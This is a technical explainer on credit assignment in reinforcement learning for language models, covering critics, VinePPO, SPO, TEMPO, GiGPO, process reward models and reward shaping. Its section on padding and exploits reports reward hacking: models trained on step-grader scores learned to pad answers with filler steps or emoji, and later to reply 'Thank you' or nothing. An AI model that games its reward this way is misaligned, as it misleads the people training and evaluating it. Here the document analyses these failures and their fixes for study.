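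The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much of what happened later flows back into a step's credit. With $\gamma = 1$ and a critic that knows the exact values, the example gives:

| Step | Value before | Value after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.13 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.58 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.20 |
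| 4 | 0.2 | 0 (reward) | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

At $\lambda = 1$, even the helpful step 1 receives half a point of blame. With an exact critic, the later differences cancel on average over many answers, because the steps that follow a good start turn out better than expected about as much as they turn out worse. All four columns therefore give the same expected gradient, but the columns further to the right are noisier.

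In practice, $\lambda$ usually applies per token, and a step may have dozens of tokens. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a drop in value 100 tokens later contributes to a token's credit with a weight of 0.6%. In a long answer, nearly all of a token's credit therefore comes from the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens, so those predictions need to be accurate.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Segment Policy Optimization* that a critic may have too little data to estimate the value of a partial answer accurately. Each prompt is in effect its own environment, with its own typical mistakes, and training may sample only eight answers to it. What the critic learns from one set of prompts may not carry over to the next.

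Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *VinePPO*. They took DeepSeekMath 7B's solutions to MATH questions, had the model continue 256 times from each step, and treated the success rate as the true value. PPO's critic was off by 0.11 on average. GRPO's group mean, which is the same at every step of an answer, was off by 0.15, so the critic gained fairly little from reading the partial answer. An error of 0.11 would also hide the +0.1 of step 1, unless the errors at neighboring steps happen to cancel.

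The critic did worse on a ranking test, in which Kazemnejad and colleagues drew five possible next steps from the same point and had it pick the one with the highest true value. For most of the training run, its choice was right about as often as a random pick. Its predictions also got worse towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memory, while later steps are too varied for that.

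The critic's explained variance, the usual diagnostic, did not reveal any of this. It measures the share of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. A critic can probably score that high by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, but this doesn't help it compare two possible next steps for the same problem.

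The measurements come from models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. Researchers are still working on critics. *TPPO* (2026) tries to improve how the critic learns, without step labels or extra samples. It cites two other recent attempts, HL-Gauss PPO and SPPO. HL-Gauss PPO trains the critic as a classifier. SPPO treats the whole answer as one decision, with a single value as the baseline instead of a value for each token.

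### Continuing from the middle

Kazemnejad and colleagues used actual continuations instead of a critic to estimate the value of a partial answer. Most simulators in reinforcement learning can restart only from the beginning, so the method doesn't work with them. It is easy to use with text because the state is the text so far, which the training code can feed back to the model.

Their method, VinePPO, divides each training answer into reasoning steps. At each boundary it draws $K$ new completions $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ from the current policy, nine by default, and computes

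$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

with $\gamma = 1$. Here $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the states before and after a step, and all tokens of the step get the same credit. The completions serve only to estimate values. VinePPO doesn't train on them, since it has no step-by-step credit for them. The same success rates can also serve as labels for a model that grades steps, a use that belongs with process rewards.

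In one MATH solution, the model had to find $a/b$ given that $(2-7i)(a+bi)$ is purely imaginary. Its chance of success was 0.4 at the start and still 0.4 after it wrote that it would expand the expression. Expanding it correctly raised the chance to 1.0, where it stayed, so the expansion got a credit of +0.6 and the other four steps got 0.

(Zhang's survey gives a different formula for VinePPO, the final reward minus $\hat{V}(s_t)$. That is the $\lambda = 1$ column of the table. It is also right on average, but it would give step 1 of the earlier example −0.5 where VinePPO's own formula gives +0.1.)

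In the experiments, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B first learned from worked solutions and then trained by reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards. Every method got 64 answers per question. VinePPO took over PPO's settings unchanged, although the experimenters had tuned them for PPO, so the two differ only in where the values come from. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

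| Model and test | Before RL | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

VinePPO beat PPO by 1.2 to 4.9 points, which is fairly clean evidence that better value estimates help. PPO's own lead over GRPO is harder to explain. Its critic could hardly rank the next steps, yet PPO beat GRPO's broadcasting in all four cases, by six points on MATH with the larger model. Perhaps even a poor critic detects the worst failures, or perhaps PPO did better because it was tuned the most extensively. Other experimenters have found PPO and GRPO about equal.

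VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy. Kazemnejad and colleagues consider this important because hard problems with checkable answers are scarce, and the model learns little more from a problem it has learned to solve.

The budget of 64 answers doesn't count the continuations, so computing time matters as much as the scores. Each VinePPO training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model, DeepSeekMath, and up to five times as long for the smaller one, RhoMath. But VinePPO needed fewer iterations, and on the same hardware it reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH 1.5 times faster with DeepSeekMath and 3 times faster with RhoMath. It also doesn't need memory for a critic, which takes about 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, including the optimizer's data.

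This balance is favorable only when answers are short. A 300-token solution with ten steps needs 90 completions, each covering half the solution on average, for a total of about 13,500 tokens. For a 23,000-token answer with 200 steps, the same calculation gives about 21 million tokens. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their experiments with long reasoning because it was impractical there.

Zhang cautions that feeding text back to a model may not restore exactly the state it was in while writing, so the estimate describes the continuation procedure that the experimenter used. Zhang recommends measuring how much repeated runs from the same point vary, and notes that a difference in value is a causal effect of the step only under further conditions.

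### How many completions are enough

A completion that succeeds with probability $p$ is a coin flip with that bias, so the average of $K$ completions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

With nine completions and $p = 0.5$, the standard error of the average is about 0.17. A step's credit is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error near $p = 0.5$ is larger by a factor of √2, about 0.24.

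In the four-step example, the true credit of step 1 is +0.1. With nine completions sampled from just before the step and nine from just after it, the estimate is negative about a quarter of the time. The estimate for step 2, whose true credit is −0.4, has a standard error of 0.21, so even this large drop is only about two standard errors from zero. Step 3 has a true credit of zero, but its estimate is typically off by about 0.19 in either direction.

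To detect a change of 0.1 at two standard errors, the standard error of the difference must be 0.05:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{K}} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad K = 200$$

That means 200 completions on each side of the step. Detecting a change of 0.05 would take 800 per side, since halving the effect quadruples the number required.

Yet VinePPO works with nine completions per boundary, and even with one, where each estimated value is 0 or 1 and the credit for a step between two boundaries can only be −1, 0 or +1. RhoMath's accuracy on MATH was 19.9% with one completion per boundary, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine, against 18.1% with PPO. An overestimate at one boundary raises the credit of the step before it and lowers that of the step after it by the same amount. Training can tolerate such errors because each answer gets new completions, so the errors average to zero over many answers.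 The critic's errors are more harmful because they can persist, pushing the policy in the same wrong direction each time a similar passage comes up.

The calculation for $p = 0.5$ gives the largest standard error. With nine completions, the standard error is 0.07 at $p = 0.95$ and zero at $p = 0$ or $1$. VinePPO's average error in the comparison with the 256-completion values was only 0.03, so most of the partial answers must have been close to certain success or certain failure.

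Nine completions are therefore enough for training, but a developer needs hundreds to tell whether a particular line made an answer worse. Even with the 256 completions used for the reference values, the difference between two values has a standard error of 0.04 at $p = 0.5$, so some of the "best next steps" in the ranking test must have been hard to distinguish from the alternatives.

### Segments and trees

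One way to reduce the computation is to estimate values at fewer points. Guo and colleagues' method, SPO, divides an answer into segments, which needn't be complete sentences or steps, and credits each segment with the change in value from its start to its end. SPO-chain, the version for short answers, marks every token whose probability was below a threshold as a cutpoint and places a boundary after every fifth cutpoint. It doesn't count tokens the model was nearly certain to write, because the value can hardly change there and estimating it again would waste completions. Within a segment, only the cutpoints get the credit.

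On GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B, SPO-chain reached 56.7%, about three points above VinePPO's published result, and spent less time generating. Accuracy was slightly higher with a boundary after every second cutpoint than after every fifth, and much lower with a boundary after every hundredth. Very fine divisions seem to add little, at least on problems this short.

But much of the gain over GRPO has another source. Guo and colleagues also tried GRPO with updates restricted to the low-probability tokens, leaving its credit otherwise the same:

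| Credit | All tokens | Low-probability tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one value per answer | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain, one value per segment | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Segment credit adds 9.3 points when both sides of the comparison update all tokens, but 3.1 when both ignore the near-certain ones. Choosing which tokens to update gave most of the benefit without any continuations. Guo and colleagues suggest that ignoring near-certain tokens focuses the credit and may also reduce overfitting.

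The chain method discards the completions it uses to estimate values. For long answers, Guo and colleagues use a tree, in which every completion also serves as a training sample. The model writes six opening segments, continues each in six ways, and then finishes each of those in six ways, producing 216 complete answers to one problem. A finished answer's value is its reward, and an earlier segment's value is the average value of its six continuations. A segment's advantage is its value minus the average value of the six segments with the same parent. This difference can also be divided by the standard deviation of those six values. Each opening segment, after which most of the answer is still undecided, gets a value based on 36 finished answers, though answers that share a second segment aren't independent evidence.

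The experimenters trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes long chains of reasoning, with limits of first 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens per answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, the results depended heavily on the limit in the test:

| Token limit in the test | Before RL | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
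| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

With a limit of 32,000 tokens, SPO-tree's lead shrinks from almost 12 points to less than one. SPO-tree seems mainly to have taught the model to use fewer tokens to reach answers it could already find. Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that more precise credit makes the model more direct. This is useful, but it is different from solving harder problems. DeepScaleR, trained with GRPO from the same starting model but with more data and longer answers, scored 87.8% at 32,000 tokens.

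TEMPO, the method of Tran and colleagues, needs no extra completions. GRPO already draws several answers to each question, and some of them begin with the same words. TEMPO merges the shared beginnings into a tree and takes as the value of each beginning the average reward of the answers that pass through it. It then adds the change in value at each token to GRPO's usual signal:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{\big(r_i - \text{mean}(r)\big) + \big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

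Suppose three of six answers are right. Four answers begin with "Let", including all three right ones, and the other two begin with "Since". The value is 0.5 before the first word, 0.75 after "Let" and 0 after "Since". GRPO would give +1 to every token in a right answer and −1 to every token in a wrong one. TEMPO gives "Let" +1.5 in the right answers and −0.5 in the wrong answer, and it gives "Since" −2. Tokens where the answers don't diverge get the same credit as in GRPO.

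The method works less well further into an answer. Suppose the wrong "Let" answer diverges from the three right ones at its tenth word. From then on no other answer shares its text, so its estimated value is its own reward of 0. The tenth word is assigned the whole drop from 0.75 to 0 and gets −2.5, even if the real mistake comes ten lines later. The mistake gets −1, like all the other tokens. TEMPO also adds its term to the broadcast one instead of replacing it. Both terms estimate the same advantage on average, so TEMPO roughly doubles the update at a branching point that many answers share.

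Tran and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models with six answers per question. On MATH, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 87.0% accuracy with TEMPO, 82.4% with GRPO and 81.6% with PPO. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 91.0%, 87.6% and 87.4%, respectively. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, TEMPO scored about three percentage points higher than GRPO for both models. With TEMPO, the larger model matched GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster on MATH and 1.6 times faster on MedQA.

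The size of the benefit is less certain than these scores suggest. In experiments that varied the number of answers per question from three to nine, TEMPO led by only about 0.5 to 2 points on MATH with the smaller model, compared with 4.6 points in the main results for the same model and test. The PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so their critic supplied only a baseline, and the failure still counted against every token in a wrong answer. These runs therefore provide little evidence of what a critic could do with a lower $\lambda$.

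Other methods branch at selected points. According to Tran and colleagues, TreeRL starts new branches at tokens where the model is uncertain, which puts more of the comparisons in the middle of an answer but requires a special sampling procedure.

### When the environment can't be restored

An agent's turn usually ends with an action in some outside environment, such as a click, a database query or an email. To sample several continuations from turn 12, the training code would have to restore the environment to its exact state at that turn. This isn't possible with a live website or after an email has been sent. Some simulators can save their state, but running new attempts from every turn of a long episode still takes a lot of compute. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an episode can take 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens.

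Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, found a way to compare actions without restoring anything. Several attempts at the same task from the same starting point tend to pass through the same situations. Agents return to the same room or the same page of search results, often because an earlier action led nowhere. Their method, GiGPO, collects all the visits to each such state after the episodes have finished. It compares the actions by the discounted return that followed:

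$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k, \qquad A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}}{F}$$

where the mean covers all visits to the state, and $F$ is either their standard deviation or simply 1. GiGPO then adds this step advantage to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole episode, $A^E$. In the notation of *State2State* (2026), the total is $A^E + \omega A^S$, where $\omega$ sets the weight of the step comparison.

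Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with WebShop, a simulated online store. In one episode, the agent clicks the second item on a results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another, it clicks "Next Page" on the same results page and never finds the product. If the purchase comes one turn after the click on the first item and three turns after the click on the second, then with $\gamma = 0.95$ the returns are 0.95 for the first item, 0.86 for the second and 0 for "Next Page". The average is 0.60, so with $F = 1$ the step advantages are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60.

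The order is right, but the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. Only the discount separates it from the right item, so the two would tie with $\gamma = 1$. Developers set $\gamma$ to 1 for single text answers to avoid penalizing length, whereas GiGPO relies on that penalty to identify detours.

Shared states are hard to find in free text because two answers that differ in one word never reach the same state again. GiGPO avoids this problem by comparing the state of the environment and ignoring how the agent got there. But the agent may remember earlier steps, which can affect how well it does from that state. An agent that has already rejected the second item is in a better position on the results page than one seeing the page for the first time, and GiGPO puts both visits in the same group. The group average is then an imperfect baseline, and the advantage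 credits the click with some of what the agent learned earlier.

Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The grouping is only a table lookup and added less than 0.002% to the training time.

How well this transfers depends on how often states repeat. In ALFWorld they repeat very often. *PGPO* (2026), which builds on the same kind of grouping, counted how many actions in its training runs shared a state. Groups of eight or more contained 81% of the actions, and only 3% of the actions had a state that no other action shared. An action like that gets a step advantage of zero, so it receives only GRPO's credit. This could be the normal case in a large codebase or on the open web, where two agents rarely see exactly the same screen.

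Grouping similar states, rather than only identical ones, might help. In a test that grouped ALFWorld states if their texts were at least 90% similar, GiGPO solved 88.0% and 84.8% of the tasks in the benchmark's two test sets, and *PGPO* reports higher scores for its own method. This shows that grouping can work without exact matches in an environment with few rooms and objects. On a bank's website, however, the same rule could group two pages that differ in one important digit.

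A learned critic doesn't need states to repeat, and several groups have returned to using one, with the turn as the unit. The critic predicts the value at each turn boundary, and generalized advantage estimation runs over turns. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight of a later temporal-difference error falls to 1% after about 90 units, which is less than one long turn when the units are tokens but covers most episodes when they are turns. The critic also has far fewer values to learn, with 64 instead of 131,000 for a software task of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

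Turn-PPO (2025) applies PPO at the level of turns. It reports that, on WebShop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, PPO was more robust than GRPO for multi-turn tasks and the turn-level version was effective. AgentPRM (Xi et al., 2025) trains a model to score an agent's turns, using temporal-difference targets instead of repeated continuations. The model can supply credit in training and help choose between candidate actions.

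When a model writes a token, the next state is certain, but an agent's action can have several results. Suppose an agent always queries the same server, and the query times out one time in ten. The agent's chance of finishing the task is 0.8 if the query works and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the value before the query is 0.73. The query's true advantage is 0, because the agent always makes it, yet the temporal-difference error is −0.63 after a timeout and +0.07 otherwise. These errors average to zero, but in any one episode the change in value reflects both the agent's choice and chance. The credits for the agent's choices therefore no longer add up to the reward minus the starting value, and the remainder is due to randomness in the environment.

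A critic may also use information that the agent doesn't have. In SWEET-RL (Zhou et al., 2025), an agent works with a simulated user on a program or a web page over several turns and has to find out what the user has in mind. During training, the critic is given the reference solution, which the agent never gets, and can assess at turn 2 whether a question was leading towards that solution. After training, the agent works without the critic. On the accompanying benchmark, ColBench, Zhou et al. report success and win rates 6 percentage points above those of other multi-turn methods.

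In a policy gradient, the baseline can use information hidden from the agent, such as the reference, as long as it doesn't depend on the action. An agent that can't see the reference can't adapt its action to it, so the subtracted term still averages to zero. But the credit for a single episode can be misleading. If the user happens to want a blue button and the agent guesses blue without asking, a critic that sees the reference will score the guess highly. Asking first does better only on average over many tasks with different colors, so the agent needs varied tasks to learn to ask from such a critic.

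## Rewarding intermediate steps

Critics and continuations assign credit based on the final reward, so they can't discourage an error that never affects it, such as writing that 24 is prime before multiplying correctly. Correcting such an error requires feedback on the step itself, which a process reward model provides automatically. This is a language model that reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step, usually with the probability that the step is correct. An outcome reward model reads the same text but predicts whether the final answer will be right.

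Training a process reward model is ordinary classification. Each step $i$ of a sample solution has a label $y_i$, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and training adjusts the model's scores $r_i$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

The hard part is getting the labels. People can write them, or a program can derive them from continuations, but the two kinds of label mean different things.

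### The first experiments with human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

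The researchers measured both the share of wrong final answers and the trace error, which is the share of solutions with correct final answers that contain at least one faulty step. For example, one model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still got the right answer, 12.

Their reinforcement learning was simpler than PPO. The model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, the code kept solutions that had the right answer or the best score, and the model then trained on those as if they were worked examples. With step scores, the code instead chose the best of 96 candidates for each step and continued from there. At test time, the system again wrote 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model:

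| Training | Choice among 96 samples | Wrong final answers (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| RL on final answers | Outcome model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation, then RL on outcome-model scores | Outcome model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
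| Imitation, then RL on step scores | Process model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitating full solutions, but more of those right answers rested on faulty reasoning. The trace error rates are rough estimates, since they come from 200 answers per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate is the average of 7.9%, which counts only errors that both raters saw, and 31.7%, which counts errors that either rater saw.

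In the last two rows, the outcome model, trained without step labels, surprisingly did as well as the process model. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can more often lead to highly rated outcomes.

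In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The researchers mostly showed the labelers wrong solutions that the current process model had rated highly, since each was certain to contain a step the model had misjudged.

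This experiment tested how well reward models select solutions, and the researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning. A fixed generator built on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and a reward model picked one. The process model scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Its picks were right on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat both the outcome model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, which the large process model labeled. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size.

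A reward model that is good at selecting solutions can still be a poor training reward. Selection only chooses among solutions the generator already produces, but training changes the generator, which can learn to produce solutions that the reward model scores too highly.

The mathematics results in both studies are now out of date. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on the same 500 problems with a single attempt at each, and that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained only with rule-based rewards for whole answers, scored 95.9%. Automatic labeling has also replaced much of the human labeling, although developers still train graders on PRM800K, the labels OpenAI published. The finding about trace error still holds, because a higher score on final answers doesn't show how the model reached them.

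### Labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids human labeling by defining a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A "completer" model finishes the solution eight times from the end of each step. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, which is the continuation estimate of the previous section. The hard label is 1 if at least one does. A process reward model learns to predict these precomputed labels, so it can score a new step without further completions.

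The researchers trained their grader on hard labels, which are lenient. If the completer succeeds with probability $p$, a step is labeled "good" with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. The dropped minus sign in the earlier example left a 20% chance of success, so that step would be labeled good 83% of the time. The step 17 × 4 = 78, with a 5% chance of recovery, would be labeled good about a third of the time. A "good" hard label therefore means that the solution is still recoverable, not that the step is correct.

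Wang and colleagues then ran PPO with a reward at the end of each step and compared it with PPO on an outcome model's score. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

| Model and test | Before RL | Outcome model | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

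The gains of 0.8 to 2.4 points come from comparing two learned graders. This comparison doesn't show whether step scores would help when a program already checks the answer.

Continuation labels also depend on which model completes the solutions. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) found a strong correlation between the two, which grew stronger in longer solutions. A grader trained on a language model's direct judgments of the steps selected better solutions than one trained on the same number of continuation labels. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models also generalize poorly to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticize each step.

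### When a bonus changes the goal

The simplest way to use step scores in training is to add them to the final reward. The policy with the highest total reward may then no longer be the one that gets the most answers right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and every step earns a bonus of 0.1. A correct three-step solution gets 1.3, while a wrong answer after twenty steps of filler gets 2.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 which bonuses avoid this problem. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and make the bonus for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ equal to the discounted change in potential:

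$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a whole trajectory of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. If the potential of every finished answer is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the prompt, so every possible answer loses the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

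The same cancellation works from any point in the middle, which gives

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q'$ is the action value with the bonuses included. The subtracted term is the same for every action available in $s$, so neither the best action nor any advantage changes. With $\gamma = 1$, the return from step $t$ becomes the final reward minus $\Phi(s_t)$, which is exactly what subtracting a baseline does. A good potential, such as the value $V$, therefore makes the updates less noisy, and a bad one makes them noisier, but both lead to the same goal.

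The condition on finished answers is easy to violate. If $\Phi$ is a grader's score and the code doesn't set it to zero at the end, the total reward includes $\Phi(s_T)$, so the model gets more reward for endings that the grader scores highly.

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. Such a bonus can still be safe in practice, depending on the task.

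However, the guarantee also limits what the bonus can do. Because the bonus can't change which policies are best, it can't correct a habit such as calling 24 a prime number when the final reward is the same with or without that habit. A developer who wants sound reasoning as well as right answers has to change the goal, and then the step scores have to be accurate.

### Padding, silence and other exploits

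Using a grader's score as the reward for each step violates the condition. A continuation-based score estimates how promising the solution is after the step. Potential-based shaping would use the change in that estimate as the reward, but the naive method uses the whole estimate at every step. A step that adds nothing to a promising solution therefore receives nearly the maximum reward.

The effect depends on how the training code combines the scores. The table compares a sound five-step solution, in which every step scores 0.9, with one in which a wrong step scores 0.1. It also shows both solutions with five harmless filler steps added, each scoring 0.9.

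| Solution | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| Sound, padded | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| One wrong step | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| One wrong step, padded | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

Under the sum, the padded wrong solution scores much higher than the sound one. With the mean, filler dilutes an error. The product penalizes every added step, even a necessary one. Of the four, only the minimum is unaffected by padding.

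Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed padding in training. They ran PPO on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with a weight of 5 for a correct answer and 1 for each step score, so if every step scored 0.9, eleven filler steps earned more than a correct five-step solution. The model learned to write steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and later wrote steps of just one word or an emoji. Accuracy on MATH was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training with a reward for correct answers alone. With the step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after the first of five epochs and then fell further.

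Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so good steps get no reward and poor ones get a negative reward. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's own. The later scores then cancel, so a step's return is its own score plus the final reward. This resembles potential-based shaping but differs because the step's own score remains in its credit. Delta also gives the last step no score, so writing another filler line can still bring slightly more reward than finishing. Applying Clip first removes that incentive, because no score is then above zero.

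Both repairs stopped the collapse. Clip reached 30.3%, Delta 30.7% and the combination 31.4%. Compared with the 30.6% from correct answers alone, the step scores were therefore worth less than one point once the model could no longer exploit them. (The gain was larger, 28.2% against 27.1%, when the model sampled its answers at random instead of always taking the likeliest token.)

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built the minimum into the return. In their method, PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and the steps after it get zero. If four steps score 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.5, their returns are −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0. The code approximates this by reweighting the scores before the usual summation:

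$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/\tau)}\; r_i$$

With a small temperature $\tau$ (0.1 in the paper), nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. The resulting credit is fairly coarse, because sound steps before an error get the same blame as the error itself, much as they would under broadcasting.

Cheng and colleagues trained a grader on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed scores, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. The model increased the steps in which it planned and avoided those in which it had to calculate, because the grader scored planning higher. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

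| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer checker on all problems | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step grader only, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step grader, plus checker on 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The step grader needed about 30% as many training steps as the answer checker to reach the same accuracy on MATH. This result is stronger than the mixed reward's five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23. The mixed reward scored 82.5% there, and the other two rewards each scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the averages of all three rewards are within a point of each other. The mixed reward's lead on Qwen2.5-7B is spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

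The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, and every run with the step grader alone eventually failed. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened at step 270, when the grader's rewards rose while correctness fell sharply. The model had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Taking the minimum removes the reward for extra steps, but each further step can lower the reward, and a phrase like "Thank you" contains no mistake to penalize. The grader reads from left to right and scores each step without access to what follows, so its scores couldn't reflect the missing solution. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this.

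### Progress under a separate prover

A grader of correctness has another weakness. Restating the question is perfectly correct and gets the model nowhere, while a wrong guess may be a useful part of the search for an answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore argue that a process reward should measure how much a step changes the chance of eventually getting the right answer. This is the advantage, but they compute it for a different model, the prover $\mu$, which takes over after the step and tries to finish the solution. In their policy gradient, the weight on a step is

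$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus.

If the model were its own prover, subtracting the baseline $V^\pi(s)$ would leave a weight of $(1+\alpha)A^\pi(s,a)$, so the update would be larger but point in the same direction as training on outcomes. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it solves the problem from almost anywhere. Neither a pointless restatement nor a real mistake changes its success rate much, so its advantages are close to zero. A very weak prover's advantages are also close to zero, because it fails from everywhere.

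A convenient prover is the model itself with $K$ attempts, which succeeds if any one of them does. Suppose one step leaves the model a 30% chance of success per attempt and another leaves it 10%. The difference between the steps is 20 percentage points with one attempt, but grows to 42 points with four attempts, when the chances are 76% and 34%. With 32 attempts, the chances are almost 100% and 97%, a difference of only about 3 points. In experiments on search with Gemma 2B, four attempts also worked better than two or 32.

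Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on improvement that rises as the prover's advantages vary more among the steps the model might take, and falls if the prover ranks those steps very differently from the model. Agreement matters because the formula credits each step with only its own progress. Progress under the prover is a change in potential, with the prover's success rate as $\Phi$, so if each step's return included all later bonuses, they would cancel and leave the best policy unchanged. Without those later bonuses, the bonus does not cancel and can push the model towards steps that help the prover more than they help the model.

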